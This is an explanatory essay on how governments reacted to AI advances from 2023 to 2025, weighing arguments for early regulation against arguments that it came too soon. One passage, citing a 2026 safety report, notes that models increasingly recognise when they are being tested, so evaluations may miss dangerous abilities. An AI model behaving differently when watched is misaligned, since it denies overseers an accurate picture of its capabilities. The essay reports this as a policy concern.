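# How governments reacted to surprising AI advances, 2023 to 2025

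## Public surprise and how it can open the way to new policy

Governments began serious work on policy for the most capable AI systems in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made those systems familiar to the public. OpenAI, an American company, launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By the end of 2023, the United States had an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the European Union had agreed to widen a pending law to cover such models. Another round of policymaking followed in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Between these two periods, OpenAI announced o1 and o3, which many specialists thought were just as important, but governments barely reacted.

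If governments were responding to what AI could do, o1 should have moved them about as much as ChatGPT did. The pattern makes more sense if they were responding to a perceived leap: an AI advance that the public or politicians experience as sudden, whether or not progress was in fact sudden. That leaves open whether the measures they took were any good. The main events up to the end of 2025 were these:

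- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 16 May 2023: a US Senate subcommittee opens its "Oversight of AI" hearings.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases a preview of o1.
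- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models.
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces o3.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1; President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
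- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a narrower safety law.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

Timing alone is weak evidence that an AI advance caused a policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek's R1 came out, but the two events were unrelated. The EU adopted the AI Act after ChatGPT's release, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out.

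### Capability, visibility and political attention

People who talk about an AI "breakthrough" often conflate sudden increases in what the best systems can do, what ordinary people can see them do, and how much time politicians spend on the subject. These increases can happen separately.

ChatGPT was mostly a jump in visibility. The model underneath was a refinement of GPT-3, which dated from 2020. The novelty for most people was a free web page where they could type a question and get a fluent answer. It had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). Google searches about AI rose at the same moment, by "several orders of magnitude" in the words of *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). (Take that loosely, since Google reports search interest on a scale from 0 to 100.)

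Machine-learning researchers were discussing DeepSeek's R1 from its release on 20 January 2025. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts that mainstream attention peaked a week later, on 27 January, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. The model had not changed during that week. Commentators compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957. On 4 February Australia issued a security direction on DeepSeek's products, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites among the official responses.

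Political attention to AI was growing well before the public noticed. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted more than three times as many mentions of AI in the bills and reports of the 2019–2020 US Congress as in those of the previous Congress, and 173 pieces of legislation touched on the subject. Public excitement did not carry over to politicians everywhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward and found, provisionally, that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed rather quiet. Even where legislators did take up AI, it remained a small part of their work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, puts it at 1.06 percent of substantive speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in 2026, though a small share of speeches can still produce a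 large law.

### How attention becomes policy

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the best-known account of how attention becomes policy back to Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. They argued in 1972 that, in organisations, problems, solutions and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably, so a solution may exist before anyone has found a problem it fits.

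John Kingdon turned this into a theory of government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using American health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a matter for government because a statistic worsens, an existing programme fails or a sudden event draws their attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and out of public view. A proposal survives if it looks workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who would have to adopt it. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to join the three streams during a policy window, a short period in which a problem has enough political attention for new measures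 to pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress how fleeting this window often is.

Public attention therefore achieves little by itself. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically, but policy does not change until people have the will and the means to act. Nobody can draft a serious law in a few weeks of excitement, so in Kingdon's account proposals that were ready beforehand have an advantage, even though they may fit the event only loosely.

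Many proposals for AI policy already existed by late 2022. American states had considered over 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized* (2026). At the federal level, Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents from 2016 to 2020. Most of their concrete proposals concerned research money, skilled workers, data and military needs. The documents mentioned ethics constantly, but often without proposing a specific measure, which on Kingdon's theory left ethics poorly placed for when a policy window opened. The European Union adapted an old proposal to a new problem. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, the Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and lawmakers added a section on models in response to ChatGPT.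 The new section relies on the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which was written for systems alone and which lawmakers left unchanged.

Kingdon says less about how long a measure lasts. One can infer that a measure that needed all three streams to pass becomes vulnerable when one of them changes, and the politics stream can change at the next election.

A focusing event, in the broad sense, is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines the term more strictly, as an event that is rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. Birkland found that what happened after such events depended on who was organised. After earthquakes, American scientists and engineers had plans for reducing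 the damage next time, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief. This suggests that proposals are more likely to succeed when an organised group can present them as the lesson of the event, and that lasting change is less likely where no such group keeps up the pressure.

By that strict definition, ChatGPT's launch barely qualifies, because it had a date but no place and caused no physical damage. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) suggests that a fixed place and time make the cause of a problem somewhat clearer. A bridge collapse, for example, draws attention to the safety of bridges. People could connect ChatGPT's launch to cheating in schools, lost jobs, disinformation or human extinction, so advocates of very different measures could each cite it as evidence.

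Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a five-stage cycle in the public's mood. At first, only experts worry about a bad condition. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes oddly confident that government can fix the problem quickly. Next, people discover how much a real solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the present arrangement. Interest then declines, partly because a newer issue draws attention, and in the last stage it revives only occasionally. Measures that promise a quick solution should do best near the peak of interest. Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes created at the peak "almost always persist" after interest fades, though often with less money than they need.

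Downs offered this observation without measuring anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by coding 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, recording whether each created, replaced or abolished a body. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak than before it, so attention had lasting effects. But the organisations kept changing. In agriculture, a third of the changes in the 1930s created new bodies, while 82 percent of those in the 1940s replaced existing ones. Peters and Hogwood gave several reasons, including changing priorities and the mistakes that governments inevitably make, and later have to correct, when they do a great deal in a short time. Their data are grouped by decade, which is too coarse to show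 much about a body that lasts fourteen months, and replacing an organisation may leave its policy unchanged. Still, on this record, a hurriedly founded AI agency is more likely to be replaced by something similar than to be abolished or become permanent.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that most policy areas spend years under the control of a small group of officials, companies and experts who share a favorable view of the subject. Policy changes little while that view is widely accepted. When it loses support, outsiders take the issue to other committees, courts or levels of government, and policy can change a great deal at once. Proposals that suit the new view and the new decision-makers win, and the resulting institutions may shape policy for decades. Baumgartner and Jones also observed that a wave of public enthusiasm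 tends to create institutions that promote an industry, as it did for American nuclear power after the Second World War, while a wave of criticism tends to bring the industry under outside control. A surprise about AI could plausibly produce either.

All of these accounts have the weakness that scholars often identify a policy window only after a law has passed. If the law is the only evidence that a window was open, the window cannot explain the law. Likewise, saying that o1 produced no policy because it was not a focusing event explains nothing if the missing policy is the only evidence. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring attention separately from its results, through search traffic, app rankings, press coverage or share prices, and by establishing who had which proposal ready beforehand. Downs's account is also hard to apply to AI. Peters and Hogwood remarked that an external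 crisis such as a war does not fade because people tire of it, and AI companies similarly kept releasing stronger models whether or not the public was paying attention.

### ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event

The most detailed measurement of the reaction to ChatGPT comes from Twitter. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its launch and 1 February 2023. A language model labelled each tweet as positive, neutral or negative and, where it could, inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles. The attitude labels matched hand labels for 87 percent of the 500 tweets checked. The study then used statistical models to relate occupation and national culture to what people wrote and how soon they first tweeted about ChatGPT.

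About half the tweets were neutral and 31 percent were positive. Programmers joined the conversation early. People whose jobs demand a lot of writing joined later and were less often positive, as were later arrivals in general. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the conversation became less positive because sceptics joined it, while the early enthusiasts kept their views. If so, a politician who followed the debate that winter could easily have mistaken a change in who was talking for people changing their minds. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the other findings, because the regression behind it uses each user's average attitude, which cannot show whether anyone's attitude changed.

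The study also gives three reasons why DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, caused much less stir than ChatGPT: text matters to more jobs, machine-written text is harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing lent ChatGPT weight. None of these reasons concerns how far the technology had advanced. The study extends the idea of a focusing event from disasters to product launches, which seems fair for public debate. However, it does not measure policy, and Twitter users are an unusual sample of the public.

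The research that does reach policy relies on interpretation. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) applies Kingdon's streams to ChatGPT's launch and finds large technology companies active in all of them, so the firms behind the surprise also helped to define the problem and supply the answers. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis. *Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2024) examines the first international initiatives on generative AI, including the British summit and a process that the G7 group of rich democracies began at Hiroshima. Such studies can trace the reasons governments gave, but they cannot compare those governments with one that was unaware of ChatGPT. By December 2024 Leicht, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought the window for new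 policy had proved too small for the ambitions of the groups who tried to use it.

### How to judge a reaction

A policy is well calibrated if it was proportionate to the evidence available at the time and addressed what that evidence showed. It is reactive if it responded more to the attention an event received than to what the event showed. A policy can be both. Suppose engineers draft a sound building code, and legislators ignore it for ten years, then pass it the week after an earthquake. Attention to the earthquake drove the vote, but the code may still be well calibrated.

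Three questions help to tell the cases apart. The first is whether the measure would have come at about the same time without the perceived leap; earlier drafts and officials' own accounts are the best evidence. The second is whether the measure dealt with what the advance had revealed or with something its sponsors already wanted. The third is whether the measure's burden was proportionate to how likely and how serious the danger looked at the time. A light duty to report information needs much less evidence to justify it than a ban does.

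Durability is an awkward measure because a bad rule can survive through inertia and a good one can fall when the other party wins an election. It therefore matters why a policy lasted or ended, for example whether a government replaced a body after learning from its faults or a new president closed it on principle.

Officials also cannot know, when they make a decision, how long the policy will last or whether the danger they fear will arrive. Those outcomes belong in the record, but separate from the verdict on the decision. The officials who drafted Biden's order in October 2023 had seen GPT-4 but not o1 or R1. If a danger they took seriously has not appeared since, that does not show they were foolish to prepare for it, any more than a danger that did appear vindicates someone who predicted it without evidence.

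## The case that governments were right to act in 2023

People who defend the measures of 2023 mostly do not claim that anyone had shown AI to be dangerous by then. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs a week afterwards that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford and others thought governments should prepare before they had proof. Their argument goes roughly like this:

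1. A government needs years to build an institution that understands frontier models well enough to test or regulate them.
2. Clear proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only when the danger does.
3. Politicians lose interest in a subject, so a government that waits may miss its chance.
4. The first measures cost little, and later governments could undo them. Most of them asked companies to report on their safety tests or set up public institutes to run more tests.
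5. Governments were therefore right to take these measures on incomplete evidence.

### The dilemmas behind the argument

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's words, quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control gets harder because groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it and obstruct attempts to change it.

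A government that acts early on a technology knows little about its effects, so the Collingridge dilemma alone does not justify early action. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge responded to the dilemma by favouring governance that adapts as evidence comes in. On that view, early action makes sense if the government can easily correct it, so the defence of 2023 depends heavily on the fourth step.

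*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The evidence dilemma thus adds to Collingridge's worry about technologies becoming hard to change, because bad policies can become hard to change too.

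The safety report that governments commissioned at Bletchley makes no policy recommendations, so it only partly supports the case for acting in 2023. It does support the claim that proof of danger comes late. Companies have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and a model's test results do not reliably predict what it will do in use. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

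Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, had already taken a side in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published the following May. He and his co-authors wrote that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They compared AI to climate change, which took decades to be acknowledged, and thought that decades could be too long for AI.

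They asserted this without calculating it, but a rough calculation shows why the idea appeals. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do £100 billion of damage. A programme costing £100 million, Britain's initial funding for its AI taskforce, would pay for itself if it cut the chance of that attack by a tenth of a percentage point. But nobody can tell whether the programme would cut the chance by that much or at all, and a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any spending. So the argument also needs some reason to believe that the preparation would help.

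The *Science* paper partly addresses the uncertainty by proposing policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such a policy. By that standard, the paper judges the first government measures useful but far too weak.

### What the officials argued

Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the American executive order. He had worried about social media for years and thought Washington had waited too long to deal with it. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from the week Biden signed, describes a meeting that spring at which the technology critic Tristan Harris told Reed that society had already fought one battle with AI, over social media, and lost. Reed concluded that officials "can't just sit back and watch". Social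 media is close to a textbook case of Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time politicians wanted to change it, the companies were rich and had legal protection.

The case for acting before there is proof is much stronger for biological weapons than for scams, and Reed feared both. He said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about homemade biological weapons, and he told Fortune (2023) that Biden was alarmed partly by fake images of himself and his dog. Fraud with cloned voices would show up as many separate crimes, which officials could count and respond to, but a biological attack might come with no such warning.

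Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, put more weight on what the government did not know. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a public interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he observed that the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space and radar, so officials understood those technologies well and could shape them. Officials lacked that understanding of frontier AI because private companies built it. Clifford similarly complained to TIME that governments have protocols for communicating with each other but had none for OpenAI or Anthropic until 2023.

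If ignorance was the problem, reporting and testing were sensible first steps. The American order required developers to hand over detailed results of their safety tests, but Buchanan stressed that it demanded little else. "It doesn't limit what they can develop," he said in the Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024).

Buchanan also argued that safety rules can speed a technology up. He told CSIS that early railways had a great many accidents until companies and the government agreed on standards, after which trains ran faster and more safely. Although this is a good argument for having standards, it is a poor argument for having them early, because in Buchanan's account the standards came after the accidents.

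Buchanan was candid about how unfinished the policy was when Ezra Klein interviewed him in March 2025 for *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He described the administration as laying a foundation for systems that would arrive after it left office. He saw no contradiction between expecting very powerful AI soon and having no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028.

In London, Clifford based his case for acting mostly on a forecast. He told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that he expected models in 2024 to involve 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment had reliably produced more capable models, but nobody, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no significant rival. Clifford expected competition to shorten such testing, and pointed out that companies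 lack the secret knowledge about weapons that some of the tests require.

Clifford and his own government disagreed about how surprising ChatGPT had been. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and said the new institute's mission was to minimise surprise. Clifford had written, in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, that it was a mistake to see ChatGPT as a watershed, because it was one point on an exponential curve. His view is easier to defend, because a government that acts on a trend can explain why it is preparing for the next model even though the present one is fairly safe.

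The British government also had a practical reason for not starting with a law. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, it told MPs that legislation takes about a year on average, while the next models were due within six months. It wanted to understand the technology better before legislating, but it thought it had to act sooner.

### How long an institution takes to build

Britain's record suggests that a determined government can put together a useful team in about six months, rather than years. The UK government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its AI taskforce and modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, with similar freedom to move quickly. Within about six months, it presented research to the ministers and companies at Bletchley, although Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, admitted to MPs that much of this work had not been peer reviewed and that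 the institute was not yet fully operational.

Hogarth's aim was harder to achieve. He wanted the government to be able to do safety research that only companies could then do, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. This meant recruiting people with scarce skills and negotiating access to unreleased models. Clifford told MPs that negotiating access was hugely complex because of the companies' commercial and security concerns. By 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), listed more than 100 technical staff. Clifford told the podcast ChinaTalk that good early recruits had made it easier to attract others. He also agreed that, with new organisations, money and the prime minister's support, he had been "playing on easy mode". Few government bodies start with those advantages, so most could expect to take longer.

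Some more systematic evidence comes from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI emergency, such as containing a model that someone had already deployed. The paper takes 13 of these and judges whether a government could do each in time under various scenarios. In most cases, it judges that a government could not without preparing beforehand. This was a pilot study, and the paper treats the results as illustrative because it assessed so few of the capabilities and used no more than two ratings for each.

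In the same paper, Mengesha and colleagues conclude that capabilities designed for one scenario rarely work well in another. Their example is Britain, which ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020 but did not anticipate in its preparations that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. That is a reason for governments to prefer skilled staff and contacts with AI companies to detailed rules about a predicted danger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and to expand or change their response as conditions change.

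### Whether attention comes back

Clifford told ChinaTalk that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, believed there was limited time to act. Clifford thought this was especially true of diplomacy with China. He said that in late 2023 China felt well behind in AI and was willing to talk. A few months later it had regained so much confidence that he doubted even a thin agreement would still have been possible. He valued the Bletchley Declaration partly because it put something in writing while that was possible.

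Interest in AI safety did come back in the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order, signed one of his own. According to the Hoover Institution, it created a voluntary arrangement for companies to share frontier models with the government before release. Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that Australia had also set up an AI safety institute by July. So 2023 was not the last chance to act. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks this is how democracy should work. He told Rob Wiblin that government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it is supposed to respond to the public's impulses.

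However, a second chance may be worse than the first. An earlier draft of Trump's order would have allowed 90 days for government review, according to The CyberWire's *Caveat* (2026), and industry representatives objected. An opinion writer in Deseret News (2026) complained that the final version let a company release its model after 30 days even if others had not had time to prepare their defences. The writer also mentioned the hope that the order would at least buy time while the government hired more specialists. If the government still needed to hire them in 2026, that is a reason to start early and then keep the specialists.

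Companies had less to object to in 2024, when Buchanan said they supported the American safety institute, than they did later. The institute's testing was voluntary, and Biden's order did not make companies wait for a review before releasing a model. Their later objections are therefore not good evidence of Collingridge's dilemma.

The claim that attention to AI fades is therefore incomplete, because attention also returns, at times officials cannot choose. When it does, a government that has kept its staff and contacts can make better use of it than one that has to start again.

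### Whether the measures were cheap and easy to undo

The British measures were cheap. The initial £100 million was worth about $126 million, roughly twice the rumoured cost of training GPT-4. The host of the CSIS interview put planned investment in AI data centres and energy by four large American companies at $300 billion for 2025 alone, more than 2,000 times as much. The total British commitment was larger than the initial sum, since Mian told MPs that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade.

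Other drawbacks would not appear in a budget. The American reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan himself called a "wartime authority", and using such a law for software sets a precedent that a later president could exploit. Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, written the week Biden signed, called the order premature and a case of regulatory capture, meaning it served the established companies. If so, the order would hurt competitors and their customers. Some measures imposed little burden mainly because they were not binding. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the companies could walk away from their Bletchley testing agreement "tomorrow".

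The measures were also easy to undo, at least in America, where the next president cancelled Biden's order with a signature. This supports the claim, because it limits the harm a mistaken measure can do, but it is a problem for the argument as a whole. If governments had to act before attention faded, the point was presumably to create something that would last, and a good measure is less useful if it can be cancelled so easily.

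The best reply is that even if the rules were dropped, a later government could still draw on officials who had learned to test models, and on companies used to dealing with those officials. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the later government keeping those officials.

These arguments do little to defend the EU's decision to extend the AI Act to general-purpose AI models. The rules were not light, since they were binding law, and they were not easy to reverse, since changing them requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Anyone who defends the decision therefore has to show that the rules themselves were sound.

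### What would count against this view

The most direct test is how quickly late starters catch up. If Australia's institute can competently examine frontier models within a year or so, then most countries had little to gain from starting in 2023. That wouldn't show that Britain should have waited too, because latecomers can borrow an earlier institute's methods and hire people it trained.

The view would also be weaker if the information governments collected changed no one's decisions. According to the 2026 safety report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows that tests can change what companies do before any disaster, though not that government testing was responsible. Researchers still want more of this information, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI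 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence about risks.

Defenders of the measures cannot count a disaster as proof of the danger and also count a quiet decade as proof that the precautions worked, because then every outcome would support them. If models became far more capable and well-designed tests repeatedly failed to find the abilities that officials feared, the case for keeping the measures would weaken, even if adopting them had been reasonable.

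## The case that governments acted too soon

Anton Leicht agrees with the defenders of the 2023 measures that advanced AI could become very dangerous, but he thinks the push for binding rules came too early. In December 2024, when he was a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, he doubted that two years of lobbying by people worried about frontier AI had made a comprehensive safety law by, say, 2028 much more likely.

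Leicht wrote that the chance to pass AI rules had come before most of the dangerous abilities existed. Advocates were asking for rules about future models that might assist a large cyberattack, make biological weapons easier to build or deceive their users. Such rules create reporting and paperwork for companies immediately, and may discourage some newcomers from competing. The benefit is avoiding a disaster years later, so nobody's life gets noticeably better in the meantime. He called this "a recipe for unpopular policies", particularly when many Americans and Europeans were already fed up with bureaucracy.

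That explains why such rules are hard to defend politically, but they may still be worth having, just as a flood wall can be worth building even though it costs money long before the flood. Unpopular rules are easier to repeal, though, so anyone who wanted the measures of 2023 to last had reason to care about public support.

Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* adds a technical reason for waiting. Early rules may fit a kind of AI that developers are about to leave behind. When European lawmakers added a section on models to the AI Act, they relied partly on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Shortly afterwards, developers began to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering. Leicht thinks California's SB 1047 would have aged just as badly. His objection does not apply to rules on transparency or whistleblowers,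 which he supports, because they make sense for any kind of AI.

### Lost credibility and organised opponents

To win support for strict rules, advocates had to make the danger vivid. Leicht noted that they usually hedged their claims carefully, but a politician who has had one short meeting remembers the engineered pandemic, not the caveats. Some decision-makers came away more afraid of AI-designed pathogens than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the models of the day posed limited biological risk, advocates who had relied on that example lost credibility. Leicht worried that officials would then disbelieve a better-founded warning.

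Earlier warnings have not obviously stopped officials from taking a danger seriously once a model poses it. In 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos alarmed senior officials in an American administration that had been committed to leaving AI alone. Leicht himself, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among them.

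Leicht also thought opponents had learned to work together during the early fights. Academics who favoured open-source AI and companies outside the leading group kept fighting SB 1047 even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. He expected them to regroup faster the next time, because they now knew each other and which lines of attack to use. Safety advocates had meanwhile gained allies who had enemies of their own. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for critics to portray the bill as an attempt to slow the use of AI. In Europe, advocates who mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked.

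Perhaps the opposition would have formed even if governments had waited. In June 2023, four months before Biden signed his order, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was already complaining that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels (Fortune, 2023). Delaying the rules would not have prevented his complaint, although a quieter campaign for them might have. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a much broader campaign that presents AI regulation as needless bureaucracy and an enemy of innovation. Companies that expect to lose money from a rule have a reason to organise against it whenever someone proposes it.

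Supporters of regulation organised too, and by January 2026 both sides had super-PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums (Leicht, 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). If the early fights helped opponents of regulation to organise, they probably helped supporters as well.

### Institutes first, binding rules later

Leicht thought governments might have done better to spend the first window building, funding and protecting AI safety institutes, and to leave binding rules for a later one. A new institute threatens few people's business, so it provokes little opposition, and it gains expertise while the danger is still uncertain. When the next window opens, politicians are likely to listen to an established public body. He attributed most of the criticism of such bodies to their connection with disputed rules, as with the EU's AI Office, which has to enforce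 the AI Act.

On this point he hardly differs from Matt Clifford and the British government, who also wanted expertise before legislation. He disagrees with those who pushed for the AI Act's rules on models, SB 1047 and other binding measures.

However, an institute without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill, and the rules that come later may be weak. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that this happened. He thinks governments wasted valuable time in 2025, industry lobbying diluted California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and frontier companies still faced no real requirement to have a good safety policy.

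Leicht was right that another window would open. On 9 September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The company whose product had started the debate was now asking for regulation. But the open window might still not produce a law. Six days later, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act in time on a proposal to slow frontier development, even though several company leaders had called for it.

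### What if progress comes in sudden jumps?

In his 2024 argument for waiting, Leicht assumed that AI would become dangerous fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms alerting people before the worst ones. He conceded that if progress came in sudden jumps, there might be no such warning, and his case would be less persuasive.

He has since moved much closer to that exception. In *A Moving Target*, he considered waiting until AI visibly affected jobs, growth or safety. But systems might stay just short of a dangerous ability for months until a minor improvement carried them past it, so governments might be sure that a new kind of AI deserved their attention only when it was too late. He went further in his ChinaTalk interview in the summer of 2026, with an argument Clifford could have made in 2023. He saw no obvious way to get a serious but survivable warning about biological misuse, and he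 expected most of the really frightening accidents to be so catastrophic that "we should do safety policy before they happen".

Leicht still prefers modest rules. His *Press Play To Continue*, from March 2026, opposes a pause in AI development and proposes starting with transparency, safety reporting, whistleblower protection and enough government staff to use the information. Independent assessors would then check whether companies kept their promises, and lawmakers would write narrow rules for whatever problems remained. He is now also open to a coordinated slowdown, which he distinguishes from an indefinite pause. He has kept the order of steps he recommended in 2024 but has largely given up the assumption that made waiting look safe.

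One way around the problem is to pass rules now that take effect only when AI gains certain abilities, as Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed in *Science*. Leicht doubts that this would work, because a vague trigger would leave companies unsure when the rules apply, and a precise one, such as a test score, would encourage developers to manipulate the result. Politicians also gain little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

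In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more worried that politics moves too slowly. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a government waits for visible harm, the models keep improving while it drafts, passes and enforces a law.

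### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to the idea behind the 2023 measures more than to their timing. He told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that companies should be free to innovate by default, as American policy had let them do on the internet since the 1990s. Biden's order, he said, treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". He wanted existing agencies to apply existing laws, such as fraud law, and to judge what AI systems do rather than how developers build them. He cited Europe as a warning, since 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American.

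That count is weak evidence about AI rules, because most of those companies grew large before governments regulated AI, and America has other advantages, such as plentiful venture capital. Biden's order let companies release models without approval, so "guilty until proven innocent" doesn't describe it as it would a licensing scheme. Thierer's legal objection is stronger. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the 1950s to encourage production, so Biden's use of it to impose duties on AI developers could be a misuse of the law no matter how dangerous AI is.

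Judging AI by its results works better for some harms than for others. If a company's chatbot defrauds customers, a regulator can punish the company and deter others, but no fine can make up for an engineered pandemic. *Radical Optionality* argues that relying on the market has a related weakness, because companies under pressure to move quickly may spend too little on safety, especially when society as a whole would bear the damage.

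In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023) rejected the fears themselves, dismissing killer software as something from the movies. On his view, a later rule against it would be no better than an early one. According to Fortune (2023), he compared the demand for regulation to Prohibition, when sincere "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful and "bootleggers" stood to profit from the ban. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* recounts his fear that large AI companies would use exaggerated risks to obtain a government-protected cartel. But Andreessen's own firm invests in technology start-ups and could lose money from regulation, and motives alone cannot settle whether the risks are real.

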